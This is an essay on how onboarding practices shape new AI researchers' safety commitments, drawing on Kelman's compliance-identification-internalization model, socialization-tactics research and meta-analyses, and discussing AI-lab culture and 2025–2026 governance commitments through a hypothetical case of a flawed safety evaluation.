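# How onboarding shapes the safety commitments of new AI researchers

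## What a safety commitment is, and how organizations socialize newcomers

Organizational socialization is the process by which an outsider learns to be a member of an organization, including what the work involves, whom to ask, and which rules people keep or ignore. Onboarding is the planned early part of this process. Companies that build advanced AI systems want onboarding to make new staff productive and also to give them a safety commitment, meaning a disposition to act on safety norms when doing so requires sacrifice, when nobody is watching, or when no rule applies. They want this because much of the safety of these systems depends on individual researchers, who test models, read the results and decide what to tell others, and no rulebook or supervisor can cover all of that. Psychologists and organizational researchers have spent about seventy years studying how people take on the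 norms of a group, almost always outside AI.

A hypothetical researcher joined an AI company six weeks ago. Two days before the launch of a new model, she opens the logs of a safety evaluation to copy some of the code. The evaluation measures how often the model gives harmful help when asked. She notices that a wrong setting capped the model's answers at a few hundred words, so the grading software may have counted some answers as harmless because they were cut off before the dangerous part. The score in the launch report may therefore be too good. Nobody else has a reason to open the logs. Company rules require the evaluation to be run and the score to fall below a threshold, and on paper both conditions are met. No rule mentions answer length. A new run would take three days and delay a team of forty people, including the manager who will write her first review.

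### Three reasons for following a norm

A researcher's reason for reporting an error is a better guide to her later conduct than the report itself. The usual way of sorting such reasons comes from the social psychologist Herbert Kelman. His *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) distinguished three processes by which one person accepts influence from another, and his *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) restated them almost half a century later.

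Compliance means accepting influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. The researcher complies if she reports the error because she expects someone to audit the logs after launch. If she learns that no audit is coming, she loses that reason to report it. The same motive can keep her quiet if her manager rewards launching on time.

Identification means accepting influence to maintain a relationship that is part of how a person sees herself. She may be trying to meet the expectations of her role, or to be like someone she admires. For example, she might correct a wrong number because her mentor always would, and she wants to be that sort of researcher. She will do this even when nobody is watching, as long as the relationship is on her mind. The behaviour may fade when she moves to another team, or when the mentor leaves on bad terms.

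Internalization means accepting influence because the behaviour fits one's own values. Here she reports the error because she thinks the people who decide on the launch should have an accurate number. Internalized behaviour tends to appear whenever those values are relevant, whoever is present. Enthusiasts for "values-based" training tend to overlook Kelman's reservation that people do not always act on an internalized value when it conflicts with other values or the demands of the situation. She may care about honest results and still not report the error, because she also cares about forty exhausted colleagues.

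People can also abandon norms they have internalized. In Kelman's scheme, compliance stops when the rewards change, identification stops when the relationship no longer satisfies the person, and internalization stops when the person changes her mind about what serves her values. At an AI company, a colleague might plausibly persuade her that launching quickly is safer because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead, and she would then stay silent without feeling guilty.

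### The evidence behind the distinction

Kelman's original experiment used Black college freshmen in the United States. Each student heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control things the students needed, another seemed attractive (someone they would want a connection with), and a third seemed to be a credible expert. The fourth, included for comparison, was low in all three respects. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one whose answers the speaker would see, one whose answers the speaker would not see but which they completed with the speaker on their minds, and one completed with the speaker neither on their minds nor going to see the answers.

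The results matched the prediction. For students who heard the powerful speaker, the change in opinion depended on surveillance. For those who heard the attractive speaker, it depended on having the speaker in mind, and for those who heard the credible speaker, it depended on neither.

Two other experiments by Kelman bear on onboarding more directly. In one, from 1953, seventh-graders received a message about comic books that contradicted their views, and then wrote essays. Some had strong instructions and an assured reward for taking the message's side, while others had much more freedom. The children under pressure conformed most in their essays, but the freer group changed their private opinions more, even when their essays had disagreed with the message. In the other experiment, from 1960, listeners heard a case for a new programme in science education. Kelman told some of them that groups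 they liked accepted the programme and groups they disliked opposed it, and explained to others how it served the value of personal responsibility. Those who heard the argument from values formed more flexible attitudes, which carried over more readily to other issues.

These experiments measured opinions on paper after a single message, with nobody's job at stake. Kelman says he built the original model around one-time, one-way communication, whereas onboarding runs for months among people who influence one another. The size of any effect in a research lab can't be estimated from these experiments. The part that carries over best is the method of removing the observer, then the relationship, and looking at what remains.

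Under Kelman's model, an employer can also influence which kind of commitment newcomers form. A mandatory course whose graders can withhold access to the computing cluster relies on control and limits choice, the conditions that Kelman says produce compliance. An admired senior colleague who explains what "people on this team" do is likely to produce identification. Internalization requires a source the newcomer finds expert and trustworthy, and a new understanding of how the norm serves goals she already has. Kelman describes internalized behaviour as more idiosyncratic than the other kinds because it gets mixed up with a person's other values. A company that achieves internalization should therefore expect its researchers to disagree about what safety requires, which it may not entirely like.

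### Four tests of commitment

Motives are hard to see, but Kelman's account implies that people with different motives should behave differently in ways an employer or a researcher could observe.

The clearest test of a safety commitment is how staff act when nobody is watching. If they flag errors in logs that a reviewer will read but ignore the same errors in logs that nobody opens, they are complying with oversight rather than committed to safety. A company could test this by planting errors in both kinds of log.

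Another test is whether a researcher reports a problem even when doing so could hurt her, though this measures the strength of her motive more than its kind. Reporting the wrong setting three months before launch takes only an email, but reporting it two days before may lose her the whole team's goodwill. Someone with sincere values can stay silent under that pressure, and someone who complies out of fear can speak up if the penalty for silence is worse, so the test is informative mainly when no one is observing her.

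A safety commitment may also have to guide a researcher in situations that no rule foresaw. Kelman ties compliance to the demands of a specific setting and identification to the expectations of a specific role. Only internalized behaviour belongs to the person's wider system of values, and the science-education experiment gives some support to the idea that it carries over to more situations. A training course might well have covered falsified results and leaked data but not answer length. The researcher has to recognize that the answer-length setting is a safety matter before she can act on it, and that takes technical skill as well as good will.

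The remaining test is how the researcher behaves after leaving the employer. Her old manager can no longer reward her, and her old colleagues are no longer around. If she still checks the settings at her next company, some of her commitment has lasted. This need not be internalization, because a person who identifies with a profession, as many doctors do, still identifies with it when she changes jobs. For an employer, that may be good enough. The test is hard to apply because her new workplace has its own norms, and an observer cannot easily separate their influence from that of her old workplace.

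The evaluation error is a demanding case because it combines secrecy, a drawback to speaking up and a gap in the rules. A researcher who stays silent could have failed because of any of these, so a company that wanted to know which would have to vary one factor at a time.

### Commitment to the employer is something else

Studies of new employees rarely run tests like these. When they measure commitment, it is usually organizational commitment, a person's attachment to the employer. Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, identified 256 studies and statistically combined the results of 183 of them in a meta-analysis. The longer-term outcomes in their main model are job satisfaction, organizational commitment, intention to quit, performance as rated by other people, and well-being, but not adherence to a particular norm.

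The short-term measures have the same gap. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a 2020 research summary by Martin Hall and Megan Paul for a workforce development centre, defines a well-adjusted newcomer as one who understands the job, feels able to do it, feels accepted, and understands the organization's culture, including its values and norms. Hall and Paul note that the common way of measuring adjustment covers the first three but typically leaves out culture. Even a good measure of whether newcomers understand a norm would not show that they hold it.

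In the evaluation case, attachment to the company could make a researcher more or less likely to report the error. She might report it to spare the company a scandal, or say nothing because the launch matters so much to everyone there. A survey of organizational commitment would give her the same high score either way. A colleague who dislikes the company and plans to leave might still report the error. A finding that some form of onboarding raises "commitment" is therefore evidence about loyalty and retention, and connecting it to safety requires a separate argument.

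### Six pairs of tactics

Most research on how organizations socialize newcomers uses the framework from *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working paper published in 1979. The paper describes socialization as a set of choices between opposite tactics. Later work has settled on six pairs. The hypothetical examples below show each choice in a research lab.

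| Pair | The first tactic in a lab | The second tactic in a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual: newcomers learn in a group, or singly | Twelve researchers start on the same Monday and spend their first fortnight together | Each researcher starts alone and learns from whoever sits nearby |
| Formal or informal: newcomers learn apart from regular staff, or on the job | New staff practise on old evaluations before they touch a live project | The newcomer joins a live project on the first day and learns by trial and error |
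| Sequential or random: the steps follow a set order, or none | She reads past incident reports, then shadows an evaluation, then runs one with a reviewer | She meets these things in whatever order her projects bring them up |
| Fixed or variable: the timetable is known, or open | She knows that she may sign off evaluations after ninety days | She may sign off evaluations once her manager feels ready to let her |
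| Serial or disjunctive: an experienced member acts as a role model, or nobody does | A senior evaluator shows her how to check a run | She fills a new post that nobody has held before |
| Investiture or divestiture: the organization affirms who the newcomer already is, or strips that identity away | The lab says that it hired her for her judgment and wants her to use it at once | The lab says that her academic habits count for nothing and starts her again from the bottom |

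Van Maanen and Schein wanted to predict whether newcomers would perform a role as their predecessors had or change it. Schein had earlier distinguished three responses to an organization's norms. A rebel rejects them all, and a conformist accepts them all. Someone who shows "creative individualism" accepts only the pivotal norms, the ones the organization cannot do without, and makes up her own mind about the rest. An AI company should want something close to this from a researcher who finds a faulty log, provided that accurate safety results are pivotal at that company and meeting the launch date is not.

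One early study tested the framework in a setting that resembles a research lab. For *Socialization practices and their consequences*, Epstein (1983) interviewed thirteen supervisors in the main engineering group of a fast-growing computer firm, which she called LINC. All twelve who discussed the climate described it as unstructured, with newcomers left to sink or swim, and ten said that people learned about job levels and career options by osmosis or by asking. The group also hired for fit, looking for people who were already individualistic and creative. Six of the theory's seven predictions held (Epstein counted a seventh pair, about competition for promotion). The study is small and relies on what supervisors said they did. Epstein did not interview the newcomers, and she based her measure of the group's innovativeness on a company document and an outside observer's assessment.

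### Where the usual grouping goes wrong

In 1986 the organizational researcher Gareth Jones sorted the six pairs of tactics into two clusters. Institutionalized tactics are collective, formal, sequential, fixed and serial, with investiture. Individualized tactics are the opposites, and largely leave newcomers to find their own way. Jones also wrote a thirty-item questionnaire that became the most common measure of the tactics, so his grouping shapes much of the evidence. For example, Ashforth and Saks found in *Socialization tactics* that business graduates whose employers used the institutionalized cluster reported being more committed to the organization and trying less to change their roles.

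Investiture sits awkwardly in that cluster. Van Maanen and Schein expected nearly the reverse. By Epstein's account of their theory, an organization that wants newcomers to conform will combine formal, collective, sequential and serial tactics with divestiture. Military basic training, with its strict timetable, shaved heads and uniforms, is the standard example. LINC is a counterexample to Jones from the other direction, since it gave newcomers almost no structure and still affirmed who they were. (Jones and the original authors differ over timetables too. Van Maanen and Schein linked fixed ones to innovation, and this was the one prediction that failed at LINC.)

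It is therefore better to treat structure and identity as separate choices. A lab can run a tightly structured programme that tells researchers their judgment is welcome, or an equally structured one that tells them to forget what they know, and these could have very different effects on whether anyone speaks up shortly before a launch. An average score for "institutionalized tactics" cannot separate the effect of the timetable from that of the affirmation. *From Outsiders to Insiders*, a dissertation on the inclusion of new employees, goes further and treats investiture and divestiture as two distinct tactics rather than two ends of one scale. That seems right for research staff, since a company might value a newcomer's mathematics while trying to break her habit of withholding results until they are perfect. Divestiture also has serious defenders outside the military. *Divestiture in professional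 socialization*, a study of business students, draws on research which holds that some transformation of identity is fundamental to becoming a professional.

The tactics also don't correspond neatly to Kelman's processes. A role model probably works mostly through identification. But one formal group course might rely on a pass mark that controls access and another on an expert whom the newcomers believe, and the two would look the same on a questionnaire about tactics. We therefore can't tell from the form of a company's onboarding what kind of commitment it produces.

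### Four views and three questions

People who think about onboarding for safety tend towards one of four views. Some favour a common structured programme, in which every newcomer learns the same norms and knows that colleagues have learned them too. Others would give newcomers room to form their own commitment, because people hold more firmly to what they have reasoned out for themselves. Sceptics think employers cannot instil much in adults and should select people who already hold the commitment. The most ambitious proposal is to model onboarding on medicine and the military, where professional training lasts far longer than any onboarding course and shapes people's sense of who they are.

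These views differ on three questions. The first is whether training changes what people do or only what they say. If it changes only what they say, the case for selection is much stronger. The second is whether a change in conduct lasts once newcomers face deadlines and see how busy senior staff behave. The effects of a short programme are the most likely to fade at this point. The third and hardest is whether strong socialization makes staff more or less willing to object. The researcher with the faulty log has to tell forty colleagues that their launch is not ready, and a method that binds her closely to them might give her the confidence to say so or a reason to keep quiet.

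## What AI companies do with new staff today

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive does much of the work of introducing staff to the company's culture himself. Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview in February 2026 that he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure the culture is good, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (2026). This is his own rough estimate, and the headline of a later version of the article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (2026), gives only the higher figure. The company had about 2,500 employees by then, and Amodei said he could hardly weigh in on every technical and product decision any more. Instead, he tries to make sure that people like working there and understand the mission, and that teams don't work against one another.

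### A talk every two weeks

His main tool is a company-wide meeting that staff call the "Dario Vision Quest". Every two weeks he brings a document of three or four pages and speaks for an hour. A large fraction of the company attends, in person or by video. Between meetings he answers employees' questions and posts his thoughts in a Slack channel. He says he avoids "corpo speak", his term for the defensive language that companies often need in public, because he wants to be known inside the company for admitting problems.

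Accounts of what he talks about differ a little. Quiroz-Gutierrez lists product strategy, geopolitics and the wider AI industry. A Chinese-language profile by 赵, *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, plays down the business side and describes frank talks about AI, politics, war and the future of society. The difference matters for safety commitment because an hour on where civilization is heading may persuade a new researcher that the work is important without teaching her how to treat a doubtful evaluation score.

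If the researcher with the faulty log worked at Anthropic, she would have had time for about three of these talks in her first six weeks. The talks don't fit the usual picture of onboarding. In Van Maanen and Schein's terms they are collective, since everyone hears the same thing, but informal, since newcomers sit among regular staff. They follow no set sequence that starts when a person joins, so someone who arrives in March hears whatever is on Amodei's mind that month. They aren't serial either, because the chief executive doesn't do the newcomer's kind of job. Amodei says he can be "unfiltered" with people he trusts and that the company tries to hire such people. The talks therefore involve some investiture, since a new employee learns that the company already trusts her.

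It is harder to say which of Kelman's processes the talks set off. A chief executive may combine the power, attractiveness and expertise that Kelman gave to separate speakers, since he controls careers, many employees presumably admire him, and he knows the subject. Compliance is the least likely result of the talk itself, which as Amodei describes it asks for no particular act that anyone could check. Identification is more likely. Amodei said he wanted everyone to "feel the mission" and to have faith that their colleagues are there "for the right reason", and both of these concern a person's tie to the group. The best case for internalization is the candour, because a leader who admits problems in front of the whole company has a better chance of being believed than one who reads out a press release. (The approach has critics. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares it with the "radical transparency"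 of the investor Ray Dalio, which some people think can make employees more closed off.)

In February 2026 Anthropic also changed a commitment that newcomers might have absorbed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more capable models, had included a pledge to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. The company dropped the pledge, citing competitive pressure and a lack of regulation. On Kelman's account, an employee who held to the pledge because she identified with Anthropic could drop it when the company did, while one who had made it part of her own values would need to be persuaded that the new policy served those values better, and might continue to disagree. Researchers' reactions to the change would therefore be better evidence of their commitment than their attendance at the talks.

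Amodei is reportedly less confident about recent hires. According to Landymore (2026), *Axios* reported in August 2026, citing one source, that he worried they were joining for the money. Landymore's article, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, is mocking, and its headline goes well beyond what *Axios* reported.

He relied on written documents long before he founded Anthropic. By 赵's account, while he was at OpenAI he pushed from 2018 for colleagues to review research for "information hazards", meaning results that a rival could exploit, before publishing it. He refused to use shared Google documents, so he wrote internal memos on a computer with no connection to outside networks, printed them, and handed them round. Colleagues found the system close to paranoid. As a way to teach a norm, though, it had an advantage over an hour-long talk, because they could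 watch a senior person put up with real inconvenience for a rule he had proposed, and a newcomer can copy that behaviour.

Amodei's remarks concern the company as a whole. They do not describe what a new researcher reads in her first week, who sits beside her when she runs her first evaluation, or whether she must pass a course before using the computing cluster. Those details would determine whether she knew that an answer-length setting could spoil a score. General material is easy to find. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, announced a free introductory course on AI safety that any company could assign (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), but an introduction to the field would not teach her how her own employer's tests can fail.

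### What the European code says about culture

Outside rules could in principle fill in those details. The most specific text on staff culture is in the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to help demonstrate that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. In Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". They also promise to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing systemic risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. Systemic risks are roughly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The people responsible range from the board down to "relevant operational teams", so the promise could cover an ordinary researcher who runs evaluations.

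The measure then gives seven examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- Staff who assess and reduce risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so, and understand the framework.
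- Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and keeps the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who take well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities.

The list doesn't include training. Its items are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory could promote a healthy culture in some other way. The survey item comes closest to setting a requirement for onboarding, because staff can't report that they understand a framework that nobody has explained to them. But the company can choose the method, and a twenty-minute video might produce the same survey answer as a month with a senior evaluator.

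Someone who joins the week after the yearly notice goes out could wait almost twelve months for the next one, unless the company also briefs people when they start. The item on retaliation covers only people who publish information or provide it to the authorities. It counts a negative evaluation as retaliation, which is relevant to the researcher with the faulty log because her manager is about to write her first review. But she is thinking of telling her own team, so the items on challenging decisions and acting on internal reports matter more for her.

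Most of these indicators measure knowledge or working conditions. A survey can show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns in general, but not that a particular person will delay a particular launch. Counts of internal reports measure conduct more directly, but a rise could mean either that people are more willing to speak up or that more is going wrong. Outsiders may also never see the figures, because the code's provision on public transparency covers summaries of safety frameworks and model reports and does not mention staff surveys.

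The item on incentives and independence seems the most useful of the seven. It would reduce what a researcher stands to lose by acting on her values, though it wouldn't change the values themselves. A company can also change incentives faster than it can change people's values.

### The White House deadlines

In the United States, six companies have accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft is not among them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external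 auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, and that the accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. The administration announced no means of enforcement.

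Dated commitments followed in December, after the companies met the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first review by an independent board committee. None of the five commitments covers staff training, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

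The White House published these dates on 3 December, which left four weeks to form the teams. A company that didn't already have one would probably have to move existing employees into it, and they would already be largely socialized. The effect on everyone else depends on how they come to see the team. The researcher with the faulty log might see it as a place to take her doubts other than to her manager, or she might conclude that catching such errors is now somebody else's job.

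An auditor encourages a new researcher to comply by making it more likely that someone will open her logs. This may work better than any talk for errors an auditor can find, but it does little for errors an auditor would not think to look for.

Employees will also weigh the Accord's promise to empower oversight staff against what they have seen. On the day the companies signed, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Duball's summary of that report, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. A newcomer who hears this story from colleagues learns that a company may ignore staff concerns, which induction sessions probably don't cover.

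### What each practice could produce

The table sorts these practices by the nearest socialization tactic and the kind of influence they could have. The last column is an inference from Kelman's theory, since none of the accounts above measured influence.

| Practice | Where it comes from | Nearest tactic | What it could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's talk every two weeks | Anthropic | Collective and informal, with some investiture | Identification; internalization where his reasons persuade |
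| Chief executive's posts and answers on Slack | Anthropic | Informal, in no set order | Knowledge; some identification |
| Leaders explain the safety framework | EU code, as an example | Collective; formal if newcomers have their own session | Knowledge |
| Yearly notice of the whistleblower policy | EU code, as an example | Collective | Knowledge |
| Anonymous staff survey | EU code, as an example | None, since it measures staff and does not teach them | Evidence about knowledge and comfort |
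| Incentives and independence for risk staff | EU code, as an example | None, since it changes working conditions | Compliance; more freedom to act on existing values |
| Internal safety team and external auditor | White House Accord | None for most staff | Compliance |

The outside rules mostly cover knowledge and compliance, understandably, because a regulator can check whether a notice went out but not what a researcher values. Anything beyond that is left to the companies, and at Anthropic much of it seems to depend on one person's ability to hold an audience's attention. That may become harder as the company grows.

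Amodei says Anthropic has done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of holding the company together and making everyone feel the mission. He is well placed to judge the mood, but not what people do when he isn't there. Comparing staff who attend the talks with staff who skip them wouldn't show whether the talks change behaviour either, because those who attend every fortnight are probably keener to begin with.

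A company could get better evidence from its onboarding with little effort. It could choose half of its new researchers at random and brief them in their first week on how evaluations go wrong, then give the other half the same briefing in their eighth week. In the fifth week, it could plant a harmless error in logs that nobody has asked them to open and count how many in each group report it. If more of the early group reported the error, the company would know that the briefing changed conduct, though it would need to plant a second error a year later to learn whether the change lasted.

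## The case for a common structured programme

Defenders of a common programme point out that new researchers spend their first weeks unsure what their job includes, whose opinion counts, and which of the company's many rules people take seriously. According to uncertainty reduction theory, which Bauer and colleagues described in 2007 as dominant in this field, people find such uncertainty unpleasant and look for information to end it. If the company doesn't provide that information, newcomers will probably get it from whoever sits nearby. A programme that everyone attends at least lets the company choose what they hear first.

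Suppose the researcher with the faulty log had spent her first two weeks with eleven other recruits, working through old evaluations that had gone wrong, including one that produced a reassuring score because the model's answers were cut short. She would recognize the wrong setting as a safety problem and know whom to tell. If her manager had once taken the same course, each would also know that the other had seen this mistake before. Her request for a three-day delay would then look more like following a shared rule and less like the personal scruple of someone who arrived six weeks ago. Even careful thought on her own could not have given her and her manager this knowledge of each other's training.

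The most ambitious argument for a common programme is that it can make safety habits part of belonging to the group. If the senior researchers a new researcher admires run the sessions, and talk about opening the logs as something people here do, then opening the logs becomes part of being one of them. In Kelman's terms, the programme aims at identification. Taking twelve expensive researchers off their projects for two weeks may also help, because it gives them a reason to believe that the company cares about safety. A little evidence supports such a symbolic effect. In surveys of 150 business and engineering graduates during their first seven months at work, institutionalized socialization was associated with better adjustment, even after controlling for how much the graduates had learned.

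### Loyal graduates who changed less

Ashforth and Saks provided some of the best-known evidence for this view in 1996. They surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates who described their socialization as institutionalized reported more commitment to their employers, stronger identification with them and higher job satisfaction. They also reported clearer roles, fewer conflicting demands and fewer symptoms of stress, and they were less inclined to quit. These results would appeal to a company worried about losing researchers to its rivals.

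Two of the results are less favourable to a structured programme. Besides trying less to change their roles, the same graduates reported fewer actual changes. Graduates with more individualized socialization also rated their own performance higher, although this may only mean that they were proud of having found their own way.

The finding on role innovation, as researchers call such changes, could be good or bad for safety. A lab wants its staff to be slow to skip a check to save an afternoon, but it doesn't want the researcher with the log to be slow to look at answer length just because her written duties don't include it. Defenders can reply that the effect depends on which role the programme teaches. If newcomers learn that an evaluator's job is to find reasons to doubt the score, someone who sticks closely to that role will report the error. We find this convincing for the kinds of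 doubt that the programme's designers thought of, but a new kind of fault would still require her to go beyond what she was taught. An overall score for role innovation also doesn't distinguish a person who adds a check from one who drops a check.

### Role models and classrooms

Meta-analyses show which parts of a structured programme are associated with good results. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007), an earlier review by Bauer's group, combined 70 samples of newcomers and tested a model in which socialization tactics improve newcomers' adjustment, which then improves satisfaction, commitment, performance and retention. The results generally supported this model.

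In the same year Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina published a meta-analysis of 30 articles that looked more closely at the tactics. In QIC-WD's summary, the two tactics most strongly connected to outcomes were support from existing employees and affirmation of the newcomer's attitudes and abilities. Training newcomers as a group, away from experienced staff, had a weaker connection. This fits poorly with the usual picture of a structured programme, in which new people sit through a slide presentation together.

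Bauer and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with more studies. They sorted the six tactics into three groups and calculated each group's correlation with four signs of adjustment. Task mastery here means a newcomer's confidence that she can do the job, and perceived fit means her sense that she suits the organization.

| Group of tactics | What it covers | Social acceptance | Role clarity | Task mastery | Perceived fit |
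|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | An experienced role model; affirmation of the newcomer's identity | .38 | .46 | .29 | .47 |
| Content | A set order of steps; a known timetable | .24 | .43 | .23 | .36 |
| Context | Training in a group; training away from regular staff | .30 | .26 | .10 | .17 |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Social tactics have the highest correlation in every column. Group training away from the job has the lowest in three of the four. Its correlation with task mastery corresponds to about 1% of the variation between newcomers, compared with about 8% for social tactics. A set order and timetable correlate with role clarity nearly as strongly as role models do. This makes sense because newcomers can learn from a timetable what the company expects.

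Each figure in the table comes from three to nine samples, and the ranking is more certain for some outcomes than for others. The margins of error for social acceptance overlap, so group training might be as good as role models at making people feel accepted. The ranges for perceived fit don't overlap (.36 to .56 for social tactics, .08 to .26 for context tactics). The table counts role models and affirmation together as social tactics, so a company can't tell from it whether it needs better mentors or only a warmer welcome.

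One useful result for defenders of the classroom is that context tactics correlated more strongly with social acceptance in individualistic and relatively egalitarian countries such as the United States (.35) than in more collectivist and hierarchical ones such as China (.13). Bauer and colleagues suggest that structure makes more difference where newcomers otherwise get little of it. They tested 71 differences and found 12 significant, including this one; three or four would be expected by chance. Still, a Californian lab with no induction might gain more from a simple group course than we would expect from the overall figures.

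If role models matter this much, bad ones could do a lot of harm. Undermining by colleagues or leaders correlated −.42 with newcomers' social acceptance and −.50 with their task mastery, although the second figure comes from only two samples. Even an excellent course on evaluation errors could have less effect if newcomers work beside someone who openly dismisses it.

*Jump-Starting the Socialization Experience* (2020), which studied the workforce most like an AI company's, also suggests that small personal arrangements matter. It followed 985 new hires at a Fortune 500 technology company through their first year, using data from the newcomers, their managers and company records. Two things that require no curriculum, meeting one's manager and having a work station ready on the first day, were among those Bauer and colleagues found important.

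### How much acceptance explains

The argument from belonging is that structured onboarding makes newcomers feel accepted, and that people who feel accepted become committed. Bauer and colleagues estimated both links in a path model, a statistical method for examining each relationship while holding the other measured factors constant.

In their model, a newcomer who rates her onboarding one standard deviation more institutionalized than average feels .11 standard deviations more accepted. One standard deviation more acceptance goes with .26 standard deviations more organizational commitment. To get the size of the whole route, we multiply the two:

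.11 × .26 ≈ .03

If commitment follows a bell curve, this effect would move a newcomer with median commitment to about the 51st percentile. The same calculation for mentoring and support from insiders gives .27 × .26 ≈ .07, or about the 53rd percentile. Mentoring therefore has more than twice the effect of general structure by this route, but both effects are small.

Acceptance seems important because it was the only sign of adjustment in the model with a significant link to all five longer-term outcomes, from job satisfaction to well-being. But the link between a programme's structure and acceptance is weak, so a highly structured programme can leave people feeling only slightly more accepted than they would have anyway.

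Most of the connection between institutionalized tactics and commitment does not go through acceptance. The model has a direct path of .21 from tactics to commitment, and acceptance accounts for only about a tenth of the total (about .27). The total for mentoring is smaller (about .19), so someone who cared only about organizational commitment, and took the direct path at face value, might reasonably spend the money on structure.

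We are reluctant to take the direct path at face value. It may reflect something real that the model did not measure, such as gratitude to an employer that has clearly made an effort. It may also only reflect newcomers who like their employer rating it highly on every question. Bauer and colleagues note that the standard questionnaire on tactics records perceptions, with items such as whether other newcomers have been "instrumental in helping me to understand my job requirements". Studies typically survey one person per organization, so nobody can tell how much of a score comes from the company and how much from the person. QIC-WD warns employers that already run a standard programme that if twelve recruits attend the same fortnight and score its structure differently, the results will give a false impression that their onboarding varied.

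Mentoring is open to some of the same doubts, since happy newcomers may also describe their mentors more kindly. But its effects appear across more outcomes, and Bauer and colleagues call it arguably the single most important influence on successful onboarding. The model in their 2007 review had no measure of mentoring and showed a stronger link between tactics and task mastery than the new model does. The older estimate of structure's effect probably included the effects of mentors and of newcomers' own proactive personalities.

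An AI company should therefore have its senior evaluators spend more time sitting beside newcomers as they read real logs, and less time lecturing. The case for a common programme still holds, because a programme can give every newcomer a mentor and set out what the two should do together. But the cohort and the classroom are probably its least valuable parts.

### What experiments add

Field experiments, in which some newcomers get a programme and others do not, are better than surveys for testing whether structured onboarding makes people loyal. Surveys cannot rule out that loyal people are more likely to describe their onboarding as structured. When researchers combined 168 results from 83 experiments and quasi-experiments in workplaces, universities and armed forces, they found that the odds of a newcomer staying were 1.46 times as high with a socialization programme as without one. If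 80 out of 100 newcomers would have stayed without a programme, about 85 would stay with one.

This is the best evidence that structured programmes cause any change, and five extra people in a hundred is a worthwhile gain from what may be a few days of training. The benefit was larger when organizers ran the programme in person and spread it out over time, and when it combined showing newcomers which behaviours make them effective, encouraging them to take initiative, and helping them form relationships.

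The most successful structured programmes seem to be those that encourage newcomers to do some things for themselves, which slightly weakens the case for a programme intended mainly to create uniformity. We would treat this comparison with caution, though. Even if newcomers were randomly assigned to a given programme, organizations were not randomly assigned the kind of programme they ran, and they probably differed in other ways. Some of the 83 studies were also quasi-experiments, without random assignment.

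Retention is still very different from learning a job. Frögéli, Jenner and Gustavsson (2023), in *Effectiveness of formal onboarding for facilitating organizational socialization*, looked for controlled or longitudinal studies of whether formal onboarding helps new professionals adjust. They screened 9,902 records and found five such studies, four of them about nurses. Three showed a significant benefit, and all three involved structured training in the work itself. Frögéli and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

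In a Taiwanese trial with 31 new nurses, an instructor led one group through simulations of common clinical situations in six sessions over three months, while the others studied on their own. The trained group began with lower competence scores but finished 1.35 standard deviations ahead. That is a very large effect, but the trial was very small and the nurses rated their own competence.

Two of the programmes had no detectable benefit. One was an American scheme for new nurses that combined an online course with an experienced supervisor. The comparison hospitals already had their own programmes, so the result shows only that the new scheme was no better than theirs. The other was a nine-hour Swedish course, tested in a trial led by Frögéli, that taught nurses about stress and how to be more proactive. The comparison group spent the same amount of time on patient care, communication, and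 a nurse's role and responsibilities. Afterwards, the proactivity group was if anything less clear about its role than the comparison group, by 0.41 standard deviations.

We take the Swedish result as a mild warning to labs whose safety induction is mostly about attitudes. New researchers might learn more from nine hours of finding faults in old evaluations than from nine hours on why speaking up matters. The fifth study, a survey of 244 new professionals in fields including software and banking, is consistent with this. Those who reported well-sequenced training on the job were clearer about their roles (a correlation of .40). The training had almost no relationship with role orientation, which usually means whether people accept a role as it is or try to change it. This kind of practical structure may therefore not come with the loss of innovation that Ashforth and Saks found, though one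 survey is weak evidence.

### From belonging to a safety norm

Like organizational commitment, the other outcomes in these studies are not safety commitments, so each needs its own argument to connect it to safety.

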